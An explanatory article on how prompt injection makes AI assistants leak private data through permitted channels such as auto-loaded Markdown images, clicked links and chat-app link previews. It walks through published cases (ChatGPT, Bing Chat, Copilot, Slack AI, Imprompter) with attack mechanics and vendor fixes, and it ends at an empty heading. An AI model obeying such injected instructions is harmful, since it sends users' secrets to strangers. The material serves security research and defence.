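# Data exfiltration by AI assistants through permitted output channels

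## How an AI assistant can be made to leak data

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model. Many assistants now read people's email, calendars and files to answer questions about them. They also read text that strangers wrote, such as incoming mail and web pages. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's text can steer an assistant into data exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who is not entitled to it. The data usually leaves through an output channel that the vendor built on purpose. An output channel is any feature through which something the assistant produces causes data to leave the system, such as displayed images, links, web requests, emails and saved files.

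### One ordinary request

Suppose an office worker types "summarise my recent emails" into an assistant. The model has no built-in information about the worker's mailbox, so the assistant first looks up emails, files or messages and adds them to the model's input. This step is called retrieval. Microsoft calls it "grounding" in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside apps such as Word and Outlook. The model's full input, called the context, is one long sequence of text containing the user's request, the retrieved documents and any earlier messages. The model uses the context to write an answer, which the assistant returns to the app for display.

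A stranger's text enters the assistant's context when the assistant retrieves data. For example, anyone who knows a user's email address can send them a message, and a request to summarise recent mail will load that message into the context alongside the user's own correspondence.

Data can get out at two later points. The first is when the assistant uses tools. The model's output may include a request to open a web page, send an email or save a file, and the surrounding software carries out that request. The second is when the chat window displays the answer. Models commonly write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the window turns into formatted text, links and images. To show an image, the browser has to fetch it from the web address given in the Markdown. That address can carry extra text after the name of the site. If the model has written a line from the user's mail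 into that extra text, the site's owner receives the line when the browser requests the image.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker control what an assistant sends out by hiding instructions in content it reads, which the assistant then follows. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of this technique. It pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, the attacker can be somewhere else and the user can be the victim. Until then, most people had pictured an attacker typing hostile requests into a chatbot.

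They described several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can plant it on a web page that a search will find, in lettering invisible to human visitors, or email it. An attacker can also get users to paste it in themselves, or use a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The team demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on their own applications built on the model GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and noticed that an attacker might not have to script the details, since a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps. They also thought it possible to attack a personal assistant that reads email, looks up personal data and sends messages accordingly.

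In a later demonstration, the victim only had to make an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker placed a malicious email in a test user's inbox, and the user then asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent found the email, treated its contents as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. No data leaked in that case, but a similar email could presumably make the agent forward a tax return, which is OpenAI's other example.

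### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. David C points out that a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, whereas a language model has only a run of text and a next token (a word or part of one) to predict.

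Instructions and data also look alike in the numbers inside the model. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE* that a conventional model gives the word "send" the same vector whether it appears in the user's request or in a stranger's email, and has to infer from context which one it is reading. They rotate the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that data and instructions look different from the first layer on. Averaged over the models they tested, this lowered the success rate of injected instructions from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one standard test and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. Many attacks on the second test still succeeded, even though every token was correctly marked.

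Commercial models use labels to mark which passages in the context come from the user, which from a tool such as a web search, and which from the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels to tell the sources apart. They wrapped identical passages in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation in which every passage was labeled as user text. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. Style therefore outweighed the label, and attackers control the style of the text they write. Across 1,000 attempts to make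 an agent exfiltrate data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where confusion about the source of text was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

Could better training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot do so completely. Part of it concerns the best possible guess at where a piece of text came from, judging by its representation inside the model. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

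½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.98, the best guesser is wrong one time in a hundred, and only with no overlap at all does the error reach zero. For the initial vectors the overlap is obvious, because instructions and emails both contain words like "you" and "write". For the deeper layers, where the model does most of its work, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible, but "impossible" is a strong word for a conclusion that leans on it. The proof also exempts systems in which software outside the model decides which actions may go ahead.

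Not every injection works. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain injected command succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one of the models, though a disguised version succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time. Even a 2 percent success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can send email for free. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

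### The lethal trifecta

If injection will sometimes succeed, it matters what a successful injection can do. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, offers a rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He names three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Anyone who can get text in front of an assistant with all three can use it to steal private data.

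A hypothetical case shows why a leak requires all three. Maria does payroll for a company, and her assistant can read her whole mailbox. A stranger sends her what looks like a delivery notice. Its lower half contains instructions for the assistant to find the staff salaries and write them into the address of an image on the stranger's server. When Maria asks for a summary of her mail, the assistant retrieves the notice and the model follows the instructions. The chat window then fetches the image, which sends the salaries to the stranger's server as part of the address.

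Removing any one of private data, untrusted content or external communication prevents this leak. If the assistant is connected only to a separate mailbox for delivery notices, the model may still obey the stranger, but it has no salaries to put in the address. If the assistant reads only mail that Maria's colleagues wrote, the stranger's instructions never reach the context. This rule has to cover who wrote the text as well as who sent it, because a colleague could forward the notice. If the window shows plain text and the assistant can neither open web pages nor send anything, the model may still find the salaries, and Maria may see a puzzling line in her summary, but nobody outside the company sees it.

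In the last version, the injection has still succeeded, so Maria's summary could still be false or leave out something important. But the attacker no longer gets the data, even though no one has solved the problem of telling instructions from content. That is why so much of the practical work on this subject concerns channels. In 2025 Willison listed seventeen cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and observed that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data leaked.

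Removing any part of the trifecta makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that cannot read strangers' mail is not much use for managing an inbox, and one without access to private data cannot answer questions about it. Several proposed designs therefore try to remove one part only for the tasks where it does harm. Giving up external communication seems to sacrifice the least usefulness, but it is hard to find every way an assistant can communicate externally, harder than it is to find all of either other part, because, as Willison notes, any tool that can make a web request can pass information to an attacker.

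### What makes a channel permitted

The stranger in Maria's case did not break a password or exploit a flaw in the mail server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot where the attacker started from the same position. The attacker had no account in the victim's organisation, could not question Copilot, and could only send an email.

The assistant does not exceed its permissions at any point in the attack. Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user has permission to see, and Copilot respects the organisation's multifactor authentication. These are sensible controls against a prying colleague or a stolen password, but they do very little against injection, because the user really is signed in and is allowed to read the salaries. Such permissions control who can read a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Each step in the theft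 (reading an email, writing an answer, loading an image) is also one that the assistant routinely performs for legitimate purposes.

Security engineers have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy". Someone with less authority than the program tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

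### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers how to keep a program from leaking data when it has legitimate outputs. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service is useless without the data, so the customer has to hand it over. If the service computes the wrong answer, the customer has that answer as evidence, but there will generally be no sign if the service passes the data to its owner.

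Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an outsider can later read, such as a file in the service owner's directory. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has good reason to produce, such as the customer's bill. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill, and a dishonest service can encode the customer's data in the amounts. Covert channels are effects that nobody meant for communication. For example, a service can alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while another program on the same machine detects the changes in speed.

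Lampson's scheme fits AI assistants fairly well. A document that an assistant saves to a shared folder is a storage channel. An image address with salaries in it is like the bill in Lampson's scheme, because both are outputs with a legitimate purpose that can have a message written into them. The adversary is different, since Lampson worried about the service's owner, and an assistant's vendor is normally honest. But Lampson wanted rules that would confine an arbitrary program, and a model that may follow any text it reads is close to being such a program.

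Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program. This works, but he called it "quite impractical". A second rule permits calls if every program called is either trusted or also confined. A third rule, masking, requires the customer to determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer works out the amount in advance, and the service can accept or refuse it. The equivalent for Maria would be an assistant whose outgoing addresses she or her company had fixed before the model read any mail.

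The easier course was to accept some leakage and limit how much data could escape. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill could still carry "a few bits or tens of bits". That may be tolerable for a payroll file, but a six-digit login code is only about 20 bits, so such a bill could reveal all of it.

### Allowlists, browser rules and clicks

Vendors mostly restrict channels with an allowlist, a list of the only web domains a system may contact. In a browser, the allowlist is usually set by a Content Security Policy (CSP), a web page's rule for which domains the browser may load content from. If the stranger's server is not on the list, the browser does not fetch the picture and the salaries are not sent. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, recommends CSP as an extra layer and not as "a first line of defense". An allowlist is also only as safe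 as the services on it, which is a modern case of Lampson's second rule.

Researchers grade attacks by what the victim has to do. A zero-click attack needs no action beyond ordinary use of the assistant, such as asking for a summary. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. A one-click attack requires the victim to click one link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack in the same product that could steal data including login codes.

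The main channels are these:

- images that the chat window loads without a click;
- hyperlinks, and link previews, in which an app automatically fetches a linked page to show its title or picture;
- relays, which are services on an allowlist that fetch or forward to addresses that are not on it;
- web requests that the assistant makes itself;
- emails that the assistant sends, and files that it saves or shares.

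## Images that load without a click

In the spring of 2023, researchers used displayed images to get private text out of commercial chatbots. Images were among the first output channels used this way. The attack needs only a chat window that displays images, with no click or tools required. At least one company's assistant still displayed images in its chat window in August 2026.

### From the answer to the server log

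In Maria's case, the salaries reach the stranger in five steps:

1. The hidden text in the delivery notice asks for an image. It supplies an address on the stranger's server and leaves part of that address for the assistant to fill in.
2. The model writes the image in Markdown, as a short description followed by the address. A web address can end in a question mark and some extra text, which websites ordinarily use for things like search terms. The model puts the salaries there.
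3. The chat window converts the answer into HTML, the language of web pages. The Markdown becomes an image tag, which gives the browser an address to load a picture from.
4. The browser requests that address immediately, as it normally does for any picture on a web page.
5. The stranger's server records the request in its log, extra text included, and the stranger reads the salaries there.

The model only writes text. Maria's browser sends the request to the stranger's server, so taking away the assistant's web tools would not stop the leak.

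The data leaks even if no picture appears. The browser has to send the full address before the server can reply, so the salaries are in the server's log before there is anything to display. The server can reply with a photograph, an error message or a single transparent pixel. A fix that only hides the picture therefore doesn't prevent the leak. The security company Checkmarx ran a test, described in its *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, in which no picture appeared in the chat but the request still reached the server.

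Encryption doesn't help either, because the stranger's server is the intended recipient and can read the extra text. It does hide the text from anyone watching the network, including Maria's employer unless the company decrypts its staff's traffic.

Marketers have long used a similar trick in newsletters. They embed an invisible picture, and the request for it shows them that the recipient has opened the message. The request reveals little else, because they have to set the picture's address before they send the newsletter. An assistant writes the address after it has read the private data, so it can include that data in the address.

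### How much one image can carry

Web addresses allow only certain characters, so the model has to encode the private text first. One common encoding, base64, writes any data using 64 letters, digits and symbols. Since 64 is 2⁶, each character carries six bits. If 2,000 characters of the address are free, one image carries

2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes.

Plain English takes one byte per character and about six per word, counting the space, so this is about 250 words. If a name and a salary take 25 bytes, the same number of bytes holds them for sixty people. URL encoding, the usual alternative to base64, leaves letters unchanged and replaces each space with a three-character code. A five-letter word and its space then take eight characters, as they do in base64, so both encodings hold the same amount of simple text.

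The figure of 2,000 is a low estimate, because many browsers and servers accept longer addresses. An answer can also contain several images, and ten would carry 15,000 bytes, or about 2,500 words.

In practice the model may be the tighter limit, since it has to write out all the encoded text in its answer. *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, acknowledges that web addresses might seem a limiting way to send large amounts of data. But many attackers don't need large amounts. An injected instruction can make the assistant search a mailbox for a password and send only that, so the attacker doesn't have to copy the whole mailbox and search it.

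Even images with fixed addresses can leak a little data. If the attacker prepares n images and the model picks one according to what it has read, the choice conveys log₂ n bits. With 64 images, that is six bits, the same as one base64 character. Stealing payroll records this way would be very slow, but four such choices are enough to convey a six-digit login code.

### ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023

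In April 2023 the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, showed how to steal a user's conversation with ChatGPT. When the victim copied text from the attacker's website, a script on the page added an instruction to the clipboard. The victim then pasted both into ChatGPT without checking what had been copied. The instruction was to display a transparent, one-pixel image with data from the conversation in its address.

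In one demonstration, Samoilenko had ChatGPT repair some code, and the server received the repaired code. In another, the instruction was to end every later answer with an image, and the server received each new question the user typed. One successful paste could thus expose the rest of the conversation, far more than fits in a single address.

Samoilenko acknowledged that the attack had limits. ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next, so an instruction that worked once could fail the next time. When ChatGPT was slow, the user might notice the odd text as it appeared. Earlier questions and code were easy to take, but passwords and API keys (secret strings that give a program access to an account) were very difficult. However, the code taken in the first demonstration contained a password, so taking code can also expose passwords.

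Samoilenko thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from showing Markdown images. OpenAI at first declined to fix the flaw and began mitigating it only in December 2023, according to an update to Willison's note about the attack, also titled *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023).

Rehberger independently found the same weakness a few days after Samoilenko. *ChatGPT Plugins*, another of Rehberger's posts, explains why the victim doesn't have to paste anything. Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch outside data, and whoever controlled that data could supply the instructions.

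Bing Chat had the same problem with web pages. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes an attack in which the injection was ordinary text on a page that the user had open while talking to the chatbot. An attacker could have placed that text in a user comment or an advertisement. The instructions took effect immediately, but Rehberger had them delay the image by two turns of conversation to show how much control an attacker had. The image's address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. Rehberger had asked for a summary of about 200 characters, or about 270 in base64, so most of the channel's capacity went unused.

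Websites have long let strangers post comments on the assumption that a comment can't read the rest of the page once the site strips out any program code. This attack undermined that assumption, because when an assistant reads the whole page, a plain-text comment can be enough for an attacker to steal whatever else is on it.

Rehberger reported the exploit to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft said it had put a fix in place. Rehberger inferred from the outside that at least part of the fix was a content security policy (CSP). This policy let the browser load images from only four addresses, all under Bing's own domain, which Bing Chat needed to show pictures it had created. Bing Chat also seemed to have put Rehberger's test domain on a blocklist, which would do little by itself, since an attacker can cheaply register another domain.

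### The same flaw in Azure, Vertex AI and GitHub

Rehberger went on to find the flaw in one product after another. On 24 July 2023 he found it in Azure AI Playground, a Microsoft site where developers try out models. The Playground could not yet fetch outside content, so an attacker depended mainly on someone pasting in hostile text, and Rehberger rated the flaw medium severity. Microsoft completed its fix on 13 September. As far as Rehberger could tell, the fix inserted a space into the Markdown for an image so that the chat window no longer recognised it as one (Embrace The Red, *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*). Markdown has more than one way to write an image, and such a fix has to catch them all.

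Google used a blunter fix for Generative AI Studio, a similar site within its Vertex AI service. It accepted Rehberger's report of 30 August 2023 within 22 minutes and confirmed the fix on 19 October. The site then seemed to display neither links nor images. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* calls this probably the best possible fix for security, especially where users don't need images. Google had rated the flaw as high in impact but low in likelihood, which is reasonable because the attack depends on pasting.

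GitHub Copilot Chat was more exposed because it routinely reads text written by strangers. It is an extension for VS Code, a program for writing software, and it answers questions about the code the user has open, which is often someone else's. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes a source file that contained instructions in a comment, a note that the computer ignores when it runs the code. When the user asked for an explanation of the code, Copilot Chat answered with an image whose address contained names and codes from earlier in the conversation.

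Rehberger reported this on 25 February 2024. GitHub replied on 6 March that the bug was valid and that it was already tracking it internally, and confirmed a fix on 12 June, after Rehberger had asked. Rehberger's impression was that Copilot Chat no longer displayed Markdown images at all, but Willison wrote in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub had blocked only images from untrusted domains. That would leave trusted domains as a possible way to get data out. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in 2025 a researcher used GitHub's own infrastructure to get private code out of the version of Copilot Chat built into GitHub, after which GitHub disabled images there completely. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral analysed, also used an image that loaded automatically.

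*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products affected by December 2024, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, several Google services and the chat app Discord. Rehberger calls the flaw one of the most common in applications built on language models. Willison's explanation is essentially the lethal trifecta, with Markdown images providing the external communication. None of the three parts looks like a mistake by itself, which may be why so many vendors combined them.

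### Imprompter's unreadable prompts

The instructions in these attacks were in plain language, and Samoilenko advised users to glance over any text before pasting it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Imprompter* that a glance might not be enough. They used an automated search to produce prompts that look like a jumble of symbols and word fragments from several languages but still make a model write the image.

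The search starts from an ordinary instruction and measures how strongly it pushes the model towards the desired output. For a conversation c, a prompt x and a desired output y, such as an image with words from the conversation in its address, the measure is

L(x) = −log P(y | c; x),

where P is the probability that the model writes y after reading c and x. A lower value means a more effective prompt. The search repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt for others and keeps the versions with the lowest values. Fu and colleagues averaged the measure over many conversations, so that the prompt would also work on new ones. They gave extra weight to the opening characters of the image notation, because an image with a mistake there will not load. To make the result unreadable, they could bar English words from the replacements. Most searches took less than a day.

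The search needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep secret. Fu and colleagues therefore ran it on models that anyone can download, then tried the results on two commercial assistants that probably used similar models: LeChat, from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. They also attacked a browsing agent they had built around Meta's Llama model. Meta's own assistant was unsuitable, partly because it removed any web address the model wrote.

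The first test on the commercial assistants used a prompt meant to extract the important words from 98 conversations. LeChat wrote a correctly formed image 84.7 percent of the time and ChatGLM 99 percent. In LeChat's images, 70.1 percent of the words occurred in the conversation, compared with 62.5 percent in ChatGLM's.

The second test targeted personal details, such as names and contact information, in 25 conversations about matters like job and visa applications. LeChat wrote the image every time. On average, it sent 41.2 percent of the personal details, or about three of the seven in a typical conversation. Personal details made up 70.4 percent of what it sent. This measure is strict because it counts useful context, such as the fact that someone is applying for a visa, as an error. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "nearly 80%" for LeChat, but the closest result for the same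 prompt is 79.8 percent, on the downloadable model.

One prompt got ChatGLM to write an image in 96 percent of conversations but extracted none of the personal details, while another extracted 63 percent of them. A well-formed image therefore doesn't prove that any valuable data has leaked.

Fu and colleagues also tried the second task with an instruction in plain English. With this instruction, LeChat wrote the image in only 44 percent of conversations, though the information it sent was somewhat more accurate. So the search made LeChat write the image more often, and it also made the attack harder to spot.

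They reported the attack to Mistral on 9 September 2024, and four days later Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying external images. ChatGLM's developers had only just begun working on a fix when the paper came out in October. The downloadable models behind these two attacks were small even then, at 9 and 12 billion parameters, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. Mistral's fix remains useful because it prevents the request that loading an external image would send, whatever the prompt.

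### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Three years after Samoilenko's attack, vendors still disagreed about whether to treat this as a flaw. In October 2025, Checkmarx showed that instructions in an online resource, such as an article, could make Microsoft's Copilot Chat leak an API key from a developer's machine through an image address. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes the Copilot Chat in related Checkmarx research as running in VS Code, so this was probably the same extension that GitHub had repaired in 2024. If so, the repair had either lapsed or never stopped every request. The second possibility would fit Checkmarx's test, in which the request went out but no picture appeared.

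Checkmarx reported the problem to Microsoft on 15 October 2025, and Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. Microsoft replied that the attack needed multiple user actions that were not the default, that it did not work reliably on different systems, and that the product displayed warnings. It also said it assumes that people at work review and trust the code they choose to run. It did not dispute that the key left the machine. The first two reasons concern how likely the attack is, and they are hard to reconcile with Checkmarx's description of it as zero-click. The point about trusted code is less convincing when the instructions can come from an article.

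ChatGPT still loaded some external images without a click in May 2026. *ChatGPhish*, by the security company Permiso, describes an attack in which a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. The summary included an image from the attacker's server, and the request for it revealed the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time. As with a tracking image in a newsletter, this was enough to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT. The attacker had fixed the image's address in advance, and Permiso did not show that any text from the conversation leaked. OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report. It classed a revised version as not applicable and later marked it as a duplicate of an earlier report.

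The most recent case concerns Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's software for managing projects and documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, found that Rovo displayed Markdown images from the model's answers. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published on 5 August, when Rovo was still vulnerable. It demonstrated a complete theft only through web requests that Rovo itself made, so the evidence that images could also leak data comes from other products that displayed them in the same way.

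Google's Gemini does not display external images, and Checkmarx agrees that this prevents the zero-click version of the attack. Gemini does display links, though, and a link's address can also hold private text, which reaches the attacker only if the user clicks. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service has already flagged as malicious, but an attacker can use a new domain that has not been flagged. Checkmarx reported this on 5 October 2025. Four days later Google closed the report as infeasible to fix, adding that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

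## Hyperlinks and link previews

Links like the ones Gemini displays leak data only when something requests their addresses. This happens when the user clicks the link or when a chat app automatically fetches the linked page to build a preview.

### Links that need a click

A Markdown link consists of visible text and an address, which need not match. Suppose Maria's company has blocked outside images. The stranger can use the hidden instructions in the delivery notice to request a link instead, with "View delivery details" as the text and the staff salaries in the address. Maria sees only the text, and if she clicks it, the salaries reach the stranger's server just as they would have with an image. The page that opens can look like a real delivery page, so she may never notice that anything went wrong.

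A content security policy that blocks outside images doesn't prevent data from leaking through a clicked link, because the click takes the user to a different page. A vendor can stop displaying links, as Google seemed to do in Generative AI Studio, but people who use an assistant to search the web or their company's files usually want links to what it found.

Requiring a click makes the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an injection works half the time and one user in ten clicks the link. The attacker gets the data in 5 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for an image that loads automatically. A careful user may also catch the attack, because hovering over a link usually shows its address. But the link appears in an answer the user asked for, from a program the user trusts, so people may click it more readily than a link in a stranger's email.

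The private data doesn't have to be in the assistant's files. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot?* describes a website with hidden instructions telling the assistant to address the user by first name and ask for a password. The assistant then offers a "Log In" link with the password already in its address. PromptArmor presents this as an illustration, not a tested attack. One defence that follows from the lethal trifecta is to cut the assistant off from all of a company's private files, but the user can still type a secret into the conversation.

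In all these cases, the attacker gets the data when the user clicks the link. Some other attacks, such as SearchLeak, start with a click that sends the attacker's prompt to the assistant.

### The Slack AI case

The best-known example of data theft by hyperlink is an August 2024 demonstration against Slack AI. Slack is a workplace chat service that divides each company's workspace into channels. Every member can search and read the public channels, but only invited members can read a private one. To answer a member's question about their messages, Slack AI retrieves messages from the private channels the member belongs to and from all public channels, including those the member has never joined.

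PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a developer who kept an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel, so they created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there. The message mentioned the service the key belonged to, so that a search for the key would also find the message. It then instructed Slack AI to reply with an error message and a link for signing in again, and to add the key to the link's address.

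The developer then asked Slack AI for the key. Retrieval found both messages and put them in the same context, and the model followed the attacker's instructions. The developer saw an error message instead of the key, with a link to sign in again. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker did not need to know the key, because the model inserted it into the link. Slack AI broke no access rule, since the developer was entitled to read both messages. Someone who asks for a key and gets a sign-in error also has an obvious reason to click the link.

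Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, which could have exposed the attack, but it cited only the developer's own private channel. Searching by hand would not have helped much, because the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of results. The developer was also unlikely to come across the attacker's channel, which other members saw only if they searched for it.

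In a second demonstration, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. A user asked for a summary of the day's messages from a particular colleague, such as a manager, and got a link to the attacker's site. The link contained no private data. PromptArmor concluded that the citation behaviour was "fairly stochastic". This may have been because the model itself selected what to cite. If so, an injection could disturb the citations like any other output, and they were not a reliable record of what the model had read.

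The key was only one example of the data at risk. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that attackers had many opportunities to plant text in a workspace, and that this text could make Slack AI put all kinds of private details into links.

### Where PromptArmor and Slack disagreed

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. After another exchange of questions, Slack replied on 19 August that it had found the evidence insufficient. It said that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, as the citation showed, and that all members can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior".

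Slack's reply was correct about search, and PromptArmor accepted that Slack AI was meant to search public channels. Its complaint was that a message in one of those channels could make Slack AI put a private key into a link to an outside site. The citation may have misled Slack, since a video of Slack AI citing the public channel could look like a search that had simply found public information. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem or how severe it was.

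PromptArmor published on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* reports a similar account from a spokesperson, who said the attacker could trick another user into sharing sensitive data by crafting a phishing link.

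Slack and PromptArmor differed on how much an attacker could take. PromptArmor wrote that an attacker could steal anything a user put in a private channel, while Slack wrote of "certain data". PromptArmor demonstrated the theft of one key. The developer's query had also brought up other messages about API keys, so PromptArmor suspected that an attacker could take secrets without naming them, but it did not demonstrate this.

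Slack and PromptArmor also differed on who could attack. Slack's description covers only people who already have an account in the workspace, and PromptArmor's demonstrations all used such an account. But on 14 August, the day of the report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents as well as messages. PromptArmor argued that an outsider could now hide instructions in a PDF, in white text for example, and wait for an employee to upload it. It called this "highly likely" to work but had not tested it, because it had finished testing before the change. The prediction was reasonable, since Greshake and colleagues had described this sort of delivery in 2023.

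Slack's account uses the word "phish", which doesn't fit this attack well. In ordinary phishing, the victim goes to a fake page and types in a secret. Here, Slack AI had put the key in the link before the victim clicked, so a user who opened the page would have lost the key even if they became suspicious and closed the page.

Slack didn't explain in either statement what the patch changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it closed the channel or only stopped this version of the attack. The lack of evidence of theft is only mildly reassuring, because when a victim clicks the link, the browser sends the data straight to the attacker's server, and Slack may have few records that distinguish that click from any other.

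### How previews remove the click

When someone posts a link in Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord or Telegram, the app often shows a preview with the page's title and a picture. To make the preview, the app sends a request to the full address in the link. If an assistant posts a link to an attacker's server with private text in the address, this request delivers the text to the attacker within moments, without anyone clicking the link. OpenAI mentions link previews and embedded images as background requests that a user may never notice.

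Rehberger, who built a chatbot for Discord in early 2023, noticed the problem there. Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots* describes how a bot could summarise a conversation and append the summary to a link, which Discord would then fetch. It also reproduces server logs from 7 April 2023 that show preview requests from Discord, Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Teams. Most of the requests were for pages that did not exist, but a failed preview leaks as much as a successful one, as does an image that fails to load.

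A link can also leak data before anyone sends it. In these logs, Telegram and Signal requested a series of addresses, each a letter or two longer than the last, evidently because they were fetching previews while Rehberger was still typing.

The request usually comes from a server that the app's owner runs, and sometimes from the user's own device. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, a page for developers, explains that Slack's servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. If Maria's assistant posts its summary in Slack, the request comes from Slack's servers, so her browser's CSP and her employer's firewall, which might have stopped an image, don't apply. The data can leak even if her assistant can't open web pages, because it only has to post a message.

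The risk was still not widely known in August 2024, when Rehberger returned to it in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* on Embrace The Red. In a post of the same title on 21 August, the day after the Slack AI disclosure, Willison (2024) called it a vulnerability "I hadn't thought about before", despite having written about prompt injection for two years.

Rehberger's 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red concerns Slack apps, which are programs that post messages into Slack on a developer's behalf. If such an app is an assistant that can read websites, instructions on a hostile website can make it write a link containing something from earlier in the conversation. Slack fetches the link as soon as the app posts it. Rehberger adds that an attacker could encode the stolen text in special characters that the screen does not show, so a reader who looked at the link would see nothing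 odd.

### Who can turn previews off

The developer of a Slack app can turn off link previews for any message the app posts. Slack has separate settings for ordinary pages and for media (images, video and audio), so the developer has to turn off both. Slack then doesn't fetch the page, which stops the leak. Slack now advises developers to consider doing this for messages written by a language model, but previews are still on by default.

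Ordinary members have less control. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how they can hide previews from their own view. This probably doesn't stop Slack's servers from requesting the linked page, since they do so when the message arrives and other members may still want the preview. The same help page notes that no preview appears if the linked page lacks the necessary data. Slack has to fetch the page to find that out, so an attacker could leave out the preview data and steal the text without a preview appearing.

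Slack's *Manage link previews* explains that administrators can see and edit a list of websites whose previews the workspace blocks. But someone adds a site to the list by removing a preview that has already appeared, and by then the attacker has the data. None of these settings lets people who use an assistant in Slack reliably prevent leaks through link previews, so they depend on the assistant's developer to have prevented them.

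### Anthropic's Slack connector

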